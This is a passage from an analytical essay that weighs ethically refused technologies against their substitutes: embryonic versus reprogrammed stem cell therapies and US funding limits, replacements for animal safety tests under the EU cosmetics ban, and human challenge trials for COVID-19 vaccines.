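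The gap between embryonic and reprogrammed cells is smaller in medicine. In *Pluripotent stem-cell-derived therapies in clinical trial*, Kirkeby, Main and Carpenter (2025) identified 116 trials of 83 products, which had treated more than 1,200 patients by December 2024. A leftover pluripotent cell can grow into a tumour, but according to reNEW, Kirkeby's research centre, nobody had reported one in these patients (*Clinical trials using human pluripotent stem cells worldwide*, 2025).

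Those totals combine both kinds of cell. *Human pluripotent stem cell registry* reports that of 96 trials in February 2022, 48 used embryonic cells and 45 used reprogrammed ones. *Elimination of tumorigenic pluripotent stem cells from their differentiated cell therapy products* puts embryonic cells at about half of ongoing trials, but adds that researchers had started nearly twice as many trials with reprogrammed cells as with embryonic ones over the previous five years. hPSCreg listed 205 clinical studies in May 2026, almost double the 2024 total. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the registry has also counted long-term follow-up of earlier patients, while Kirkeby and her colleagues left out any trial they could not confirm.

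In March 2026, Japan gave the first approvals for therapies made from reprogrammed cells (JST, *Japan gives first-ever approval to regenerative medicine products using iPS cells*, 2026). The leading embryonic therapies are still in trials.

| Therapy | Cell source | Condition | Early results | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amchepry | Reprogrammed | Parkinson's disease | 7 patients; new cells made dopamine in all 6 whom doctors could assess | Conditional approval in Japan, March 2026 |
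| ReHeart | Reprogrammed | Severe heart failure | 8 patients; all had milder symptoms | Conditional approval in Japan, March 2026 |
| Bemdaneprocel | Embryonic | Parkinson's disease | 12 patients; benefits for up to three years | Phase III trial recruiting, March 2026 |
| Zimislecel | Embryonic | Type 1 diabetes | 12 patients on the full dose; 10 off insulin after a year | Remaining doses postponed, January 2026 |

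The Japanese approvals reflect Japan's rules more than they show which cells are better. Japan lets companies sell a regenerative therapy once they have confirmed that it is safe and can reasonably expect it to work, then gives them seven years to prove that it does. Hiroshi Kawaguchi, a surgeon quoted by the British genetics and fertility news service BioNews, called the evidence very limited because the trials were tiny, lasted only one or two years and had no randomised control groups.

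Bemdaneprocel's first trial had more patients than Amchepry's, and its developer, BlueRock Therapeutics, is now running a more demanding trial. *A Study to Investigate the Efficacy and Safety of Bemdaneprocel in Adults*, listed on ClinicalTrialsFind, has a target of 102 participants, uses sham surgery for comparison, and is due to complete its main measurements in February 2027. Shapiro (2026), in *AAN 2026*, reports that patients in the first trial still had better control of their movements after three years. Japan does not seem to object to the cells' embryonic origin. According to BlueRock, it gave bemdaneprocel a special designation for pioneering therapies in December 2025.

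Zimislecel has produced the most striking results of the four. It consists of insulin-producing islet cells, which doctors infuse into a vein leading to the liver. Vertex, its American developer, usually describes the cells only as "stem cell-derived". But the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) lists a phase III trial for type 1 diabetes among the uses of embryonic cells, and that description fits zimislecel. Before treatment, the 12 patients made no detectable insulin of their own, and each had suffered at least two dangerous episodes of low blood sugar in a year. From the third month after treatment to the end of the first year, none of them had another.

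All the patients had to take drugs that suppress the immune system. Two of the 14 people in the wider study died. Investigators attributed neither death to the cells, but they linked one, from meningitis, to these drugs. Vertex had planned to finish dosing in the first half of 2025 and apply for approval in 2026. But in January, Vertex (2026) announced that it had enrolled everyone but postponed the remaining doses while it analysed a manufacturing issue.

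Reprogrammed cells could make immune suppression unnecessary if doctors used the patient's own cells, but both Japanese products come from donors. *A comprehensive analysis of induced pluripotent stem cell (iPSC) production and applications* found that only six of 20 trials of reprogrammed-cell treatments used the patient's own cells. Making a separate product for each patient is slow and expensive, so companies have mostly given up one of the main advantages of reprogrammed cells over embryonic stem cells.

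Opponents of embryonic research see its record as a failure. Snead and Kheriaty (2026), writing for the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, note that 28 years after Thomson's discovery no therapy made from embryonic stem cells has full approval anywhere. No therapy made from reprogrammed cells does either, though these cells arrived nine years later. American restrictions are probably not the main reason for the slow progress, since British scientists had public money for embryonic research throughout and also have no approved therapy. The main obstacle has probably been the difficulty of turning any pluripotent cell into pure, safe and working tissue. Both kinds of cell face that problem, and researchers who started with reprogrammed cells could use methods that others had developed on embryonic ones.

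### The American funding dispute of 2026

On 23 January 2026, NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines for federal funding and asked the public whether other cells could replace them. Scientists may keep using the 503 lines already approved, more than 200 of which carry mutations linked to disease. NIH said that it had approved no new line since December 2023, and that its spending on embryonic cells had been roughly flat since 2019 while spending on reprogrammed cells was rising.

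Snead and Kheriaty urge NIH to reject embryonic research even if it would lead to treatments. Louttit argues similarly, quoting two scholars to point out that rules protecting human research subjects also hold science back, and are meant to. Both arguments rest on a side-constraint, so listing scientific benefits cannot refute them. Louttit also worries that many Americans may refuse treatments made from embryonic cells. That would matter for public health, but people hesitated over COVID-19 vaccines for many reasons, and vaccine refusal is a poor guide to whether someone with advanced Parkinson's disease would refuse such a treatment.

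He also cites the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who supported embryonic research in 2001. Gould did not regard an early embryo as a human life, but said he would gladly get equally flexible cells another way, even if it took considerably more time and money. For people who share Gould's view, the dispute now depends on whether reprogrammed cells are as good as embryonic ones.

The ISSCR maintains that reprogrammed cells cannot fully replace embryonic stem cells, and it wants NIH to lift the pause. FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, takes the same position in *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility* (Randolph, 2026). The University of Wisconsin–Madison, where Thomson derived the first lines, gives the most detailed list of uses without a substitute in *Share your feedback with the NIH*.

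One such use is as a standard of comparison. Reprogrammed cells can carry harmful mutations that arose in the skin or during reprogramming, and they do not reproduce every feature of embryonic cells. To detect these differences, researchers need unreprogrammed cells. This is a strong reason to keep some embryonic lines, but the existing ones may be enough, since they can grow indefinitely.

Embryonic cells are also harder to replace in research on infertility and on mutations that kill an embryo. No adult has such a mutation throughout the body, so nobody can donate skin cells that carry it. Gene editing can put a known mutation into reprogrammed cells, which helps in many of these cases. The case for new embryonic lines is strongest where editing is less useful, which is when scientists do not know the mutation or when an embryo has a whole extra chromosome.

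The university also says that laboratories would have to rebuild many genetically engineered lines with other cells. That would be expensive, but they would only have to do it once. Its argument that new embryonic lines would reduce immune rejection by adding genetic diversity is less convincing, because researchers can reprogram cells from almost anyone.

The pause affects only new lines. Ending all federal funding, as Louttit proposes, would also deprive many university laboratories of their standard of comparison. Late-stage trials would probably be less affected, because companies such as BlueRock and Vertex sponsor them. NIH closed the consultation on 24 April 2026 and does not appear to have announced a decision.

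### Fetal tissue as a parallel test

NIH ended its support for research using human fetal tissue from elective abortions the day before it paused new embryonic lines, BioNews reports. NIH argued that scientists could turn to organoids (small clumps of tissue grown in the laboratory), chips lined with living cells, and computer models. It also cited falling demand. HealthDay's *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* puts NIH spending on such projects at $53 million in 2024, down from $115 million in 2018. But the first Trump administration's restrictions on this funding lasted from 2019 to 2021, so part of the decline may be due to policy rather than to scientists finding better alternatives.

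Fetal tissue research should test the substitutes sooner than embryonic stem cell research will. Stem cell lines keep growing, so the 503 approved lines will limit any loss for years, as stored halon has for airlines. Most work on fetal tissue needs fresh supplies, and federally funded laboratories have to change their methods or stop. Anita Bhattacharyya, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who already works with reprogrammed cells, told ABC News (2026) that she had still hoped to apply for an NIH grant to study fetal tissue, and now cannot.

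Researchers with private money, and those in many other countries, can continue. In a few years economists could compare American output with that of other countries, as Furman, Murray and Stern did for embryonic stem cells. The researchers who continue can also check organoids against real tissue and publish the results, which will make the substitutes easier for Americans to develop than if everyone had stopped.

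## Replacing animal tests: where substitutes match and where they do not

Organoids and chips lined with living cells, which NIH proposed in place of fetal tissue, are also candidates to replace laboratory animals in safety testing. Before companies sell a chemical, cosmetic or medicine, they need to know whether it will harm people. For most of the past century they have tested it on rats, mice, rabbits and dogs. These tests are themselves a substitute for feeding untested chemicals to people, which few would accept. The capability at stake is knowing what a substance does to people. Animal tests provide that knowledge imperfectly, so a replacement could be better.

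In 1959 the zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch proposed three aims for humane experiments, now called the Three Rs. Replacement means using a method without live animals, reduction means using fewer animals for the same purpose, and refinement means causing them less pain. Only replacement satisfies someone with a side-constraint against harming animals. Reduction and refinement allow the experiments to continue and make minimizing suffering a goal, in Nozick's sense of the word.

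### A ban with a fixed date

European Union lawmakers first voted in 1993 for a ban, starting in 1998, on selling cosmetics with ingredients tested on animals. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Animal Testing Provisions in Regulation (EC) 1223/2009* (2013) states that this date had no scientific basis, because no validated alternative existed at the time. The Commission postponed the ban twice. In 2003 lawmakers set new dates and took away the Commission's power to change them.

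Companies had to stop testing finished cosmetics on animals in the EU in September 2004, and ingredients in March 2009. A marketing ban began in March 2009 to prevent them from testing abroad and selling the products in the EU. It exempted tests for the most complex health effects until 11 March 2013. In 2011 the European Commission reported that substitutes for those tests would not be ready in time, but it kept the deadline.

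According to the impact assessment, no EU law other than the cosmetics ban forbade animal testing whether or not an alternative existed. That makes the ban closer to Nozick's model than the CFC phase-out or the American limits on stem cell funding are. It still has gaps, because companies may rely on animal tests from before the deadlines and on those done to comply with a different law.

### Two questions about skin

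In the traditional test for skin irritation, which dates from the 1940s, technicians put a chemical on a rabbit's shaved skin and score the redness and swelling. The substitute uses a small disc of human skin that laboratories grow from donated cells. Technicians apply the chemical, rinse it off and measure how many cells survive. If half or fewer survive, the chemical counts as an irritant. A similar test identifies corrosive chemicals, which destroy skin outright.

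Dagmar Jírová and colleagues (2010) compared both methods with results from human volunteers, who wore patches of diluted or mild chemicals for up to four hours. Of 16 chemicals that had irritated rabbits, only five irritated people. The rabbit test agreed with the human results for 56% of the chemicals, and tests on two brands of reconstructed skin agreed for 76% and 70%. The sample was small, but nothing in it suggests that people lost protection when laboratories stopped using rabbits for this purpose.

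Animal tests for skin sensitisation, the process by which a chemical causes an allergy, were harder to replace because the process has four steps. The chemical binds to proteins in the skin, skin cells switch on defensive genes, immune cells called dendritic cells become active, and the dendritic cells make other immune cells multiply. *Reduced specificity for the local lymph node assay for lipophilic chemicals* lists an accepted laboratory test for each of the first three steps. The standard mouse test measures the fourth.

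None of the three laboratory tests is good enough alone. *Standardisation and international adoption of defined approaches for skin sensitisation* (Casati, Asturiol and colleagues, 2022) describes how scientists combined them under fixed rules. The simplest rule is a majority vote. A laboratory runs two of the tests, and if they disagree, the third decides. If each test were right 80% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. Real errors overlap, so the gain is smaller. In 2021 the OECD, whose test guidelines most industrial countries accept, adopted this rule and two others as Guideline 497.

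The guideline also compares the methods with human data. The mouse test caught 94% of the chemicals that cause allergies in people, but cleared only 22% of those that do not. The majority vote caught 89% and cleared 88%. The human data included few harmless chemicals, so the 22% and 88% figures are very uncertain. Still, the substitute appears to miss slightly more allergens and raise far fewer false alarms. Regulators could reasonably call that equal protection, although people allergic to the missed chemicals might disagree.

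Before the ban, experts told the Commission that the science for replacing sensitisation tests would take until 2017–2019 and regulatory acceptance another three to six years. Guideline 497 arrived near the early end of the combined range. The experts could give no date for replacing tests of repeated-dose toxicity, reproductive toxicity and cancer.

| Safety question | Usual test animals | Substitute in 2026 |
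|---|---|---|
| Skin corrosion and irritation | Rabbits | Accepted |
| Skin sensitisation | Mice, guinea pigs | Accepted |
| Eye irritation | Rabbits | Accepted for many chemicals |
| Harm from repeated doses | Rats, dogs | Partial |
| Harm to fertility or unborn young | Rats, rabbits | Partial |
| Cancer | Rats, mice | Partial |

### When the old test is the standard

Laboratories usually validate a new method by checking whether it gives the same answers as the animal test, which can show that the method is similar but never that it is better. Suppose an animal test is right about people for 80 chemicals out of 100. A perfect substitute would agree with it on only those 80, so its measured accuracy would be 80%. A worse test that repeated all 20 of the animal test's errors and added ten of its own would score 90%.

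Animal tests don't always agree with each other. *Prediction of Skin Sensitization with a Particle Swarm Optimized Support Vector Machine* reports that the mouse test and an older guinea pig test for sensitisation gave the same answer for 82 of 92 chemicals, or 89%. It would be unreasonable to require a cell test to match the mouse test more closely than the guinea pig test does. The mouse test also seems to give more false positives for chemicals that dissolve in fat, and a cell test that correctly cleared those chemicals would be counted as wrong if the mouse test were the standard.

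Human data solve the problem where they exist. *Use of human predictive patch test (HPPT) data* explains that the experts behind Guideline 497 reviewed mouse results and old human patch tests for 196 substances, removed errors, and estimated how much each kind of result varied. But researchers cannot ethically give people cancer or damage their fertility to check a test, so human evidence of these effects comes mostly from accidents, workplace exposure and medicines.

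Animal tests are also least reliable where they are hardest to replace. Gottmann and colleagues (2001) compared separate rodent cancer studies of 121 chemicals and found that the results agreed for only 57% of them. Because repeated animal tests often disagree with each other, a substitute cannot reliably match them.

Medicines allow the best comparison of animal tests with human outcomes because doctors record what happens to patients. Olson and colleagues (2000) examined 150 drugs that had proved toxic in people. Animal studies had shown a corresponding effect for 71% of the human toxicities, and rodent studies alone for 43%. These figures leave out drugs that companies dropped after animal tests, some of which would have been dangerous to people and others safe, so nobody can use them to calculate how much protection animal testing provides overall.

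### Effects on a whole body over time

Skin irritation occurs where the chemical touches the skin, usually within hours. Even an allergy begins with a chain of events that scientists can identify and test separately. In a repeated-dose study, by contrast, animals receive a substance daily for 28 or 90 days, and pathologists then examine dozens of organs and tissues. Reproductive studies can run from before mating until the offspring mature, and cancer studies usually last about two years.

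Animal studies cover interactions that a single tissue cannot reproduce. The liver may turn a harmless chemical into a poison that damages the kidneys, or a small change in one gland may alter hormone levels throughout the body. Some substances accumulate so slowly that a week-long experiment would miss the harm. Animal studies can also reveal damage that nobody thought to look for, whereas a cell test checks for a specific kind.

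Scientists could run many cell tests to cover the whole body, but the false alarms would add up. Suppose 40 tests each wrongly flag 1% of harmless chemicals, and their errors are unrelated. Together they would flag 33% of harmless chemicals. If each test wrongly flagged 5%, together they would flag 87%. Regulators therefore need a way to decide which signals matter at the doses people encounter, as well as better individual tests.

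A partial substitute can still be useful. The Commission's 2013 assessment describes a cell test for signs of cancer that cost €12,000–35,000 per substance and took two to seven weeks. The animal study cost €1–1.5 million and took three years. A company with 50 candidate ingredients could afford to screen them all with the cell test and discard the worst early, but it could not prove that the rest were safe.

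### A liver on a chip

In *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt to test a substitute for part of this work against human experience. They used 870 chips, each a small piece of clear, flexible plastic with two narrow channels. A porous membrane separates liver cells in one channel from blood-vessel and immune cells in the other, while fluid flows past. The cells came from human donors, though reprogrammed stem cells could also supply human tissue for such tests.

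Ewart and colleagues tested 27 drugs with known effects on the human liver, including seven pairs of a toxic drug and a chemically similar but safer one. The researchers exposed the chips to various doses for about a week and looked for damaged cells, leaked liver enzymes and falling production of albumin, a protein that healthy livers make. The staff who dosed and analysed the chips did not know which drug was which.

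The study reports that the chip caught 13 of 15 toxic drugs (87%, with a 95% confidence interval of 61.5% to 96%) and wrongly flagged none of the three safe ones. A chip that wrongly flagged a third of all safe drugs would still flag none of three about 30% of the time, so the study is weak evidence about false alarms.

The result also depends on the threshold for calling a drug toxic. The team divided the lowest harmful dose on the chip by the concentration in patients' blood, and called a drug toxic if the ratio was below the threshold. With a threshold of 50, which earlier researchers had used for small balls of liver cells, the chip detected 12 of the 15 toxic drugs. The team got the higher figure by adjusting for the share of each drug that binds to proteins and then choosing a threshold of 375, which maximised detection on these same drugs without a false alarm. A fair test would fix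 the threshold first and try it on new drugs. Most of the team worked for Emulate, which makes the chip.

Ewart and colleagues suggest that a drug has a roughly 87% probability of harming people if the chip gives a warning, but 87% is the share of toxic drugs that the chip catches. If 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs are toxic to the liver, and the chip catches 87 of them but also flags 10% of the 900 safe ones, it gives 177 warnings, of which 87, or 49%, are correct. The probability that a warning is correct depends on how common toxic drugs are and on the false-alarm rate, and three safe drugs are too few to establish that rate.

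The choice of drugs matters even more, because all the toxic ones had reached patients after animal studies failed to stop them. A chip that catches most of these drugs adds valuable protection if companies use it alongside animal tests. But the study can't show what would happen if companies stopped testing on animals, because it did not include the dangerous drugs that animal tests had caught. Ewart and colleagues propose using the chip before animal studies, to weed out bad candidates and reduce the number of animals used.

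They estimate that liver damage accounts for 13% of the clinical trial failures that are due to safety problems. Preventing 87% of those would cut safety failures by about 11%, which they calculate would be worth some $3 billion a year to the industry. They tested the chip only on small-molecule drugs, and left out one recommended drug because it harms the liver through an immune reaction that the chip could not reproduce.

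### Rabbits, crabs and a copied protein

Animal tests for fever-causing contaminants have had two successful substitutes. Bacteria killed by sterilisation leave behind fragments that can cause a dangerous fever, so manufacturers of injected medicines have to check for these substances, called pyrogens. From 1942, the official American method was to inject a sample into rabbits and take their temperature.

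In the 1960s Frederik Bang and Jack Levin, at Johns Hopkins University, developed a test using horseshoe crab blood, which clots on contact with endotoxin, the most common bacterial pyrogen. American regulators began to accept it in place of the rabbit test in 1977. The new test was faster and more sensitive and measured how much endotoxin a sample contained, so for most products drug makers lost nothing by switching.

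The test that replaced rabbits uses blood from horseshoe crabs. Companies catch hundreds of thousands of the crabs a year on the American Atlantic coast, drain part of their blood and return them to the sea. Fisheries managers assume that about 15% die as a result, and some studies have found up to 30%. Like the gases that replaced CFCs, the substitute raised a new objection, although someone who cares much more about rabbits than crabs might still consider it progress.

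Scientists in Singapore then copied the gene for Factor C, the crab protein that reacts to endotoxin, so that cultured cells could produce the protein without crabs. A commercial test went on sale in 2003. The European Pharmacopoeia, which sets official quality standards for medicines, added a separate method for it in 2021, and the American equivalent followed in 2025. Most of the delay therefore came after the invention. For years only one company sold the test, and throughout those two decades firms that wanted to use it had to do extra work to show that it matched crab blood.

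Crab blood and the copied protein detect only one kind of pyrogen, endotoxin, so some products still had to be tested on rabbits. A test using human immune cells can also detect the others. Europe's pharmacopoeia has included this test since 2010, and in 2024 its governing commission voted to remove the rabbit test from its standards for individual products. The rabbit test was easier to replace than a 90-day study because pyrogens cause one well-understood reaction, and because rabbits and people respond to similar doses of endotoxin. A laboratory could check the new test against a known quantity of pyrogen.

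### What the cosmetics ban changed

The number of animals used for cosmetics testing inside the EU fell from 8,988 in 2004 to 344 in 2009. But the Commission estimated that about 90% of testing for cosmetics already took place outside the EU in 2008. It estimated that 15,000 to 27,000 animals a year were used abroad, and could not say how many the marketing ban would spare.

Like the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, the marketing ban reduced the benefit of moving tests abroad but did not remove it, because companies also test to meet other countries' rules. Citeline, a trade publication, reports in *Animal-Tested Cosmetic Ingredients In The EU* that such tests do not necessarily trigger the ban, and that a company may still sell the product in Europe if it can prove it safe without those results. Better figures may come by 2028, when the Commission plans its first report on animals used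 outside the EU to meet EU chemicals rules.

Chemicals law weakened the ban further. REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, requires safety data on substances that companies make or import at more than one tonne a year. The cosmetics ban applies to tests done to protect consumers, but REACH also requires data on risks to factory workers and the environment. Knight, Rovida and colleagues (2021), in *Continuing Animal Tests on Cosmetic Ingredients for REACH in the EU*, searched the REACH database and found 419 files for substances with no reported use except cosmetics. Of these, 63 (15%) included animal tests completed after the relevant ban. Most companies had relied on other methods, but the European Chemicals Agency sometimes rejected these and demanded new animal tests.

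In November 2023 an EU court upheld such a demand against the German manufacturer Symrise, for two ingredients used only in sunscreens. Cruelty Free International's *We call for strengthening of Cosmetic Products Regulation* (2026) argues that the ruling gives chemicals law precedence over the ban. The objectors have a point, since the animals suffer the same harm whether the test protects a worker or a customer. But if cosmetics were exempt from REACH, it would still be unclear whether the ingredients were safe for workers, and somebody would have to accept more risk or find another way to measure it.

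The number of new ingredients the ban prevented is much less clear. Before 2013, a large cosmetics company introduced about 80 ingredients a year that were new to its products. The Commission expected such a company to lose the eight that no industry had used before, because no safety data on them would exist. In the worst case, the company would lose another 21 to 36 that other industries had used but not tested sufficiently. The forecast loss ranged from a tenth of new ingredients to more than half, though the Commission considered the high end unlikely.

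In 2019 the Commission still maintained that the ban limited companies' ability to introduce ingredients, according to a summary in the European Parliament's *Cosmetic products. Recast. "Cosmetics Regulation"* (2019). Yet most member states reported no case of a manufacturer unable to sell a product for lack of an alternative test. These reports are weak evidence that the ban caused no loss, because inspectors check products in shops, and a company that cannot prove an ingredient safe will usually drop it long before then.

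A set of Commission slides, *Cumulative impact of legislation* (2025), again gives about 80 new ingredients a year for large companies and 22 for small and medium-sized ones. Both numbers are identical to those for 2000–2009, so the Commission may have reused them. If they were new counts, they would suggest that the ban had no effect. A better study would compare ingredients used only in cosmetics with similar ones for detergents, before and after 2013.

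Some in the industry blame regulators more than science for keeping products off the market. Erin Hill, who heads an industry group on cosmetics safety, told Citeline that companies trust the new methods but cannot register products because regulators do not trust them. The history of the copied crab protein makes her claim plausible. For tests of repeated doses, however, regulators have better grounds for doubt, because nobody has yet shown that any set of substitutes would detect the harms an animal study detects.

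The ban may also have encouraged research. According to the Commission, laboratories validated 6 alternative methods between 1998 and 2002 (1.2 a year) and 13 between 2003, when lawmakers set the final deadlines, and 2009 (1.9 a year). There is no comparison group, and some growth was likely anyway because the EU's validation centre had opened only in 1992. But cosmetics companies matched €25 million of EU money for research on repeated-dose toxicity, and researchers on many projects gave the ban as a reason for their work. Still, the ban did not produce a full substitute for the tests that most needed one.

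### Plans without an end date

In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a roadmap that aims to make animal studies the exception in drug safety testing within three to five years. It starts with monoclonal antibodies, proteins designed to bind to one target in the human body. Animal tests often predict these antibodies' effects in people poorly. In 2006 six volunteers in London became critically ill from an antibody that monkeys had tolerated at 500 times the dose. Congress removed the legal requirement for animal tests of new drugs in 2022, so the FDA can change much of its practice without a new law.

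The British government followed in November 2025 with a strategy that sets dates for individual tests. It promised to end regulatory animal tests for skin irritation, eye irritation and skin sensitisation by the end of 2026, and to cut some studies on dogs and monkeys by 2030. The earliest deadlines are for tests that already have substitutes. These deadlines can speed up the adoption of substitutes, but they do little to show whether the harder tests can be replaced.

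The European Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (June 2026) has the broadest aim, to replace all animal testing in chemical safety assessment. Between 2015 and 2023, companies and laboratories in the EU used over 15 million animals for regulatory tests, almost 40% of them to assess chemical safety. The Commission lists 22 actions and more than 30 recommendations for particular tests. It promises to adopt or propose the legal changes for the short-term ones by the end of 2029, but sets no date for ending animal testing.

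Unlike the cosmetics ban, the plan makes replacement conditional. New methods must protect people and the environment as well as the current ones do, though they no longer have to supply the same information. This is a better standard, because people want protection from harmful chemicals, not predictions of their effects on rats. But the Commission first has to establish how much protection animal tests provide, which it lists as a long-term task.

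## Technologies given up without an equal replacement, and the bias in choosing cases

The CFC and stem cell cases are well known partly because both ended with substitutes. To judge how often a refusal is only a temporary detour, we also need cases where people gave up a technology and got nothing as good in return. A few researchers have tried to collect such cases, mainly to find out whether governments or scientists could hold back artificial intelligence.

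### Two collections of cases

The research group AI Impacts keeps a public list called *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. To qualify as a "resisted temptation", a technology must have offered somebody a large gain, and concern about harm to others must have outweighed that gain. Ethical objections and risks to distant people both count. A product that a company drops because nobody buys it does not qualify. AI Impacts has investigated three cases.

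| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions and local opposition |
| Deliberate infection to test COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Caution of research ethics boards |

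The group also lists over a dozen candidates it has not investigated, including airships, genetically modified crops and CFCs. Most users of CFCs found good substitutes, so inclusion on the list does not imply a lasting loss.

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, surveys a wider range of candidate cases, with a long list that includes delays and abandonments of almost any origin. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Japan's shoguns restricted firearms for 250 years, Soviet officials cancelled an early computer network, and most of the 31 to 38 states that considered or began nuclear weapons programmes gave them up. Maas says that genuine moral or safety concerns explain only a few of his cases. His list is therefore good evidence that useful-looking technologies often go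 unbuilt, but much weaker evidence of what societies lose when they refuse a technology on ethical grounds.

In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts concludes from the three investigated cases that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. Korzekwa's main doubt is whether anyone was really tempted to pursue these technologies. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but AI Impacts puts the net gain to a large country that acted alone at about $10 billion. A technology can go unused because nobody could profit enough from it, whatever people thought of its morality.

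### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers. To test a vaccine, they give it to some volunteers and a placebo to others, then expose everyone to the germ. In an ordinary field trial, they vaccinate thousands of people and wait for some to fall ill in daily life.

Researchers running a challenge trial choose when to infect volunteers, so they can follow the immune response from its start. In the British COVID-19 study described in *Human SARS-CoV-2 challenge uncovers local and systemic response dynamics*, scientists sampled volunteers' noses and blood the day before giving them the virus and repeatedly afterwards. Researchers can't time samples this way in a field trial, because nobody knows when a participant will meet the virus. In a challenge trial, researchers can also detect infections without symptoms, and they can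 study a disease that has become too rare for a field trial.

Challenge trial results do not always carry over to ordinary life. *Strategic and scientific contributions of human challenge trials for vaccine development* (Abo, Jamrozik and colleagues, 2023) compared challenge trials with later field results. A killed cholera vaccine gave 64% protection in a 1986 challenge trial and 58–75% in the field. But an influenza vaccine that seemed 60% effective in 22 volunteers was only 2% effective in a repeat trial with 118. Volunteers are usually young and healthy, and researchers aim for mild illness, so a trial may reveal little about severe disease in older people. According to *Vaccine-enhanced disease*, a short trial with about 100 participants would also miss harm that appears only as immunity fades.

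Human challenge studies have a good safety record. Abo and colleagues cite a review of 187 studies with more than 10,000 participants, which found 23 serious adverse events linked to the infection and no deaths or permanent injuries. According to *Mixed-methods study assessing the acceptability and feasibility of Human Challenge Studies*, one reason is that researchers have traditionally chosen germs that cause mild disease or that a drug can reliably cure. COVID-19 met neither condition in early 2020.

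Field trials also depend on infections, and more participants may fall ill in them than in challenge trials, but the researchers do not cause the illness. Someone who wants as few participants as possible to get sick might therefore prefer a challenge trial, while a side-constraint against infecting people would rule it out.

### How much time it could have saved

In March 2020, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) proposed replacing the final, largest stage of vaccine testing with challenge trials, and suggested this could save many months. *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates* (Berry, Berry and colleagues, 2020) simulated alternative trial designs. The table adds up its assumptions for a field trial with 30,000 participants and a challenge trial with 250.

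| Stage | Field trial of fixed length (days) | Challenge trial (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the virus and facilities | 0 | 30–120 |
| Enrolling participants | 120 | 1 |
| Two doses, and time for immunity to develop | 56 | 56 |
| Watching for infections | 180 | 14 |
| Application and official review | 120 | 120 |
| **Total** | **476** | **221–311** |

Most of the challenge trial's large speed advantage disappears if researchers running a field trial check the results at intervals and stop once the answer is clear. They can then finish the whole process in as little as 246 days. In the scenario where people become more careful as deaths rise, a challenge trial with 30 days of preparation finishes about a month before this field trial and prevents 8,000 more American deaths. With 90 days of preparation, it finishes about a month after the field trial, and about 8,000 more people die.

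The real field trials were faster still. Pfizer and Moderna began enrolling participants on 27 July 2020 and had results in November, 15 to 16 weeks later. Under Berry and colleagues' assumptions, a challenge trial starting on the same day, with the virus ready, would have shown by early October whether the vaccine worked. But they also assumed that regulators would want a safety study of 5,000 people, which takes 106 days. Even if the safety study had also started on 27 July, it would have ended around 10 November. A challenge trial would have saved little time unless developers had started it well before July or regulators had accepted less evidence of safety.

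Advocates who estimate a much larger saving assume an earlier start. The Actuary's *Human Challenge Studies* assumes that vaccination began in August 2020 and estimates that this would have saved 200,000 to 300,000 or more American lives. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that estimated a saving of one to eight months, or between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life. The upper figure is exactly eight times the lower, so the whole range comes from uncertainty about the number of months.

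*Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) traces the three serious attempts to run such studies, none of which was ready by August 2020. The American NIH ordered a supply of virus that month but treated challenge trials as a last resort, and the virus was not ready until after regulators had authorised the first vaccines. Johnson & Johnson had a stronger motive, because it was behind its competitors and feared that infections would fall before it could finish a field trial. It paid for its own supply of virus, but regulators authorised its vaccine in February 2021, before the challenge trial was ready. In Britain, the government's Vaccine Taskforce had asked a respiratory specialist to explore the idea by May 2020, and researchers gave the virus to the first volunteers in March 2021.

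Ethical reluctance probably slowed the NIH, and Rosenheck thinks manufacturing could have gone faster. But Johnson & Johnson's experience suggests that willingness alone would not have produced a challenge trial in time. AI Impacts' estimate of 100,000 to 1 million lives therefore looks much too high as a count of the lives lost by refusing challenge trials for the first vaccines. Korzekwa's own summary is more modest, putting the loss at more than a month and "many thousands" of lives.

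The field trials also succeeded quickly because the virus was spreading fast. In Berry and colleagues' slow-spread scenario, a challenge trial prevents more deaths than the flexible field trial even with 90 days of preparation, though only about 500 more. Had the first vaccines failed while infections were low, refusing to run challenge trials could have done much more harm.

### Questions that nobody answered in time

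Rosenheck lists uses for the trials beyond testing the first vaccines, such as finding out whether a smaller dose would protect people and so stretch the supply, whether people could mix vaccines, and which cheap vaccines that needed no deep freezing deserved funding for a large trial. Answers in early 2021 might have helped poorer countries most, but Rosenheck considers these benefits too hypothetical to create a duty to run the trials.

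Researchers who postpone a method may find it harder to use later, as has happened with COVID-19 challenge trials. The British researchers gave the virus to 36 young adults who had never had COVID-19 or a vaccine. Most people now have some immunity, so a trial of a new vaccine needs a dose strong enough to overcome it. *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection* describes an Oxford study that tested doses up to 10,000 times the original to find such a dose.

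Preparation could make challenge trials more valuable in the next pandemic. *Human infection challenge in the pandemic era and beyond* recommends agreeing on ethical criteria and approval procedures beforehand. Nobody can manufacture an unknown virus in advance, but Berry and colleagues estimate that a challenge trial would be two months faster than a conventional trial if both took equally long to set up.

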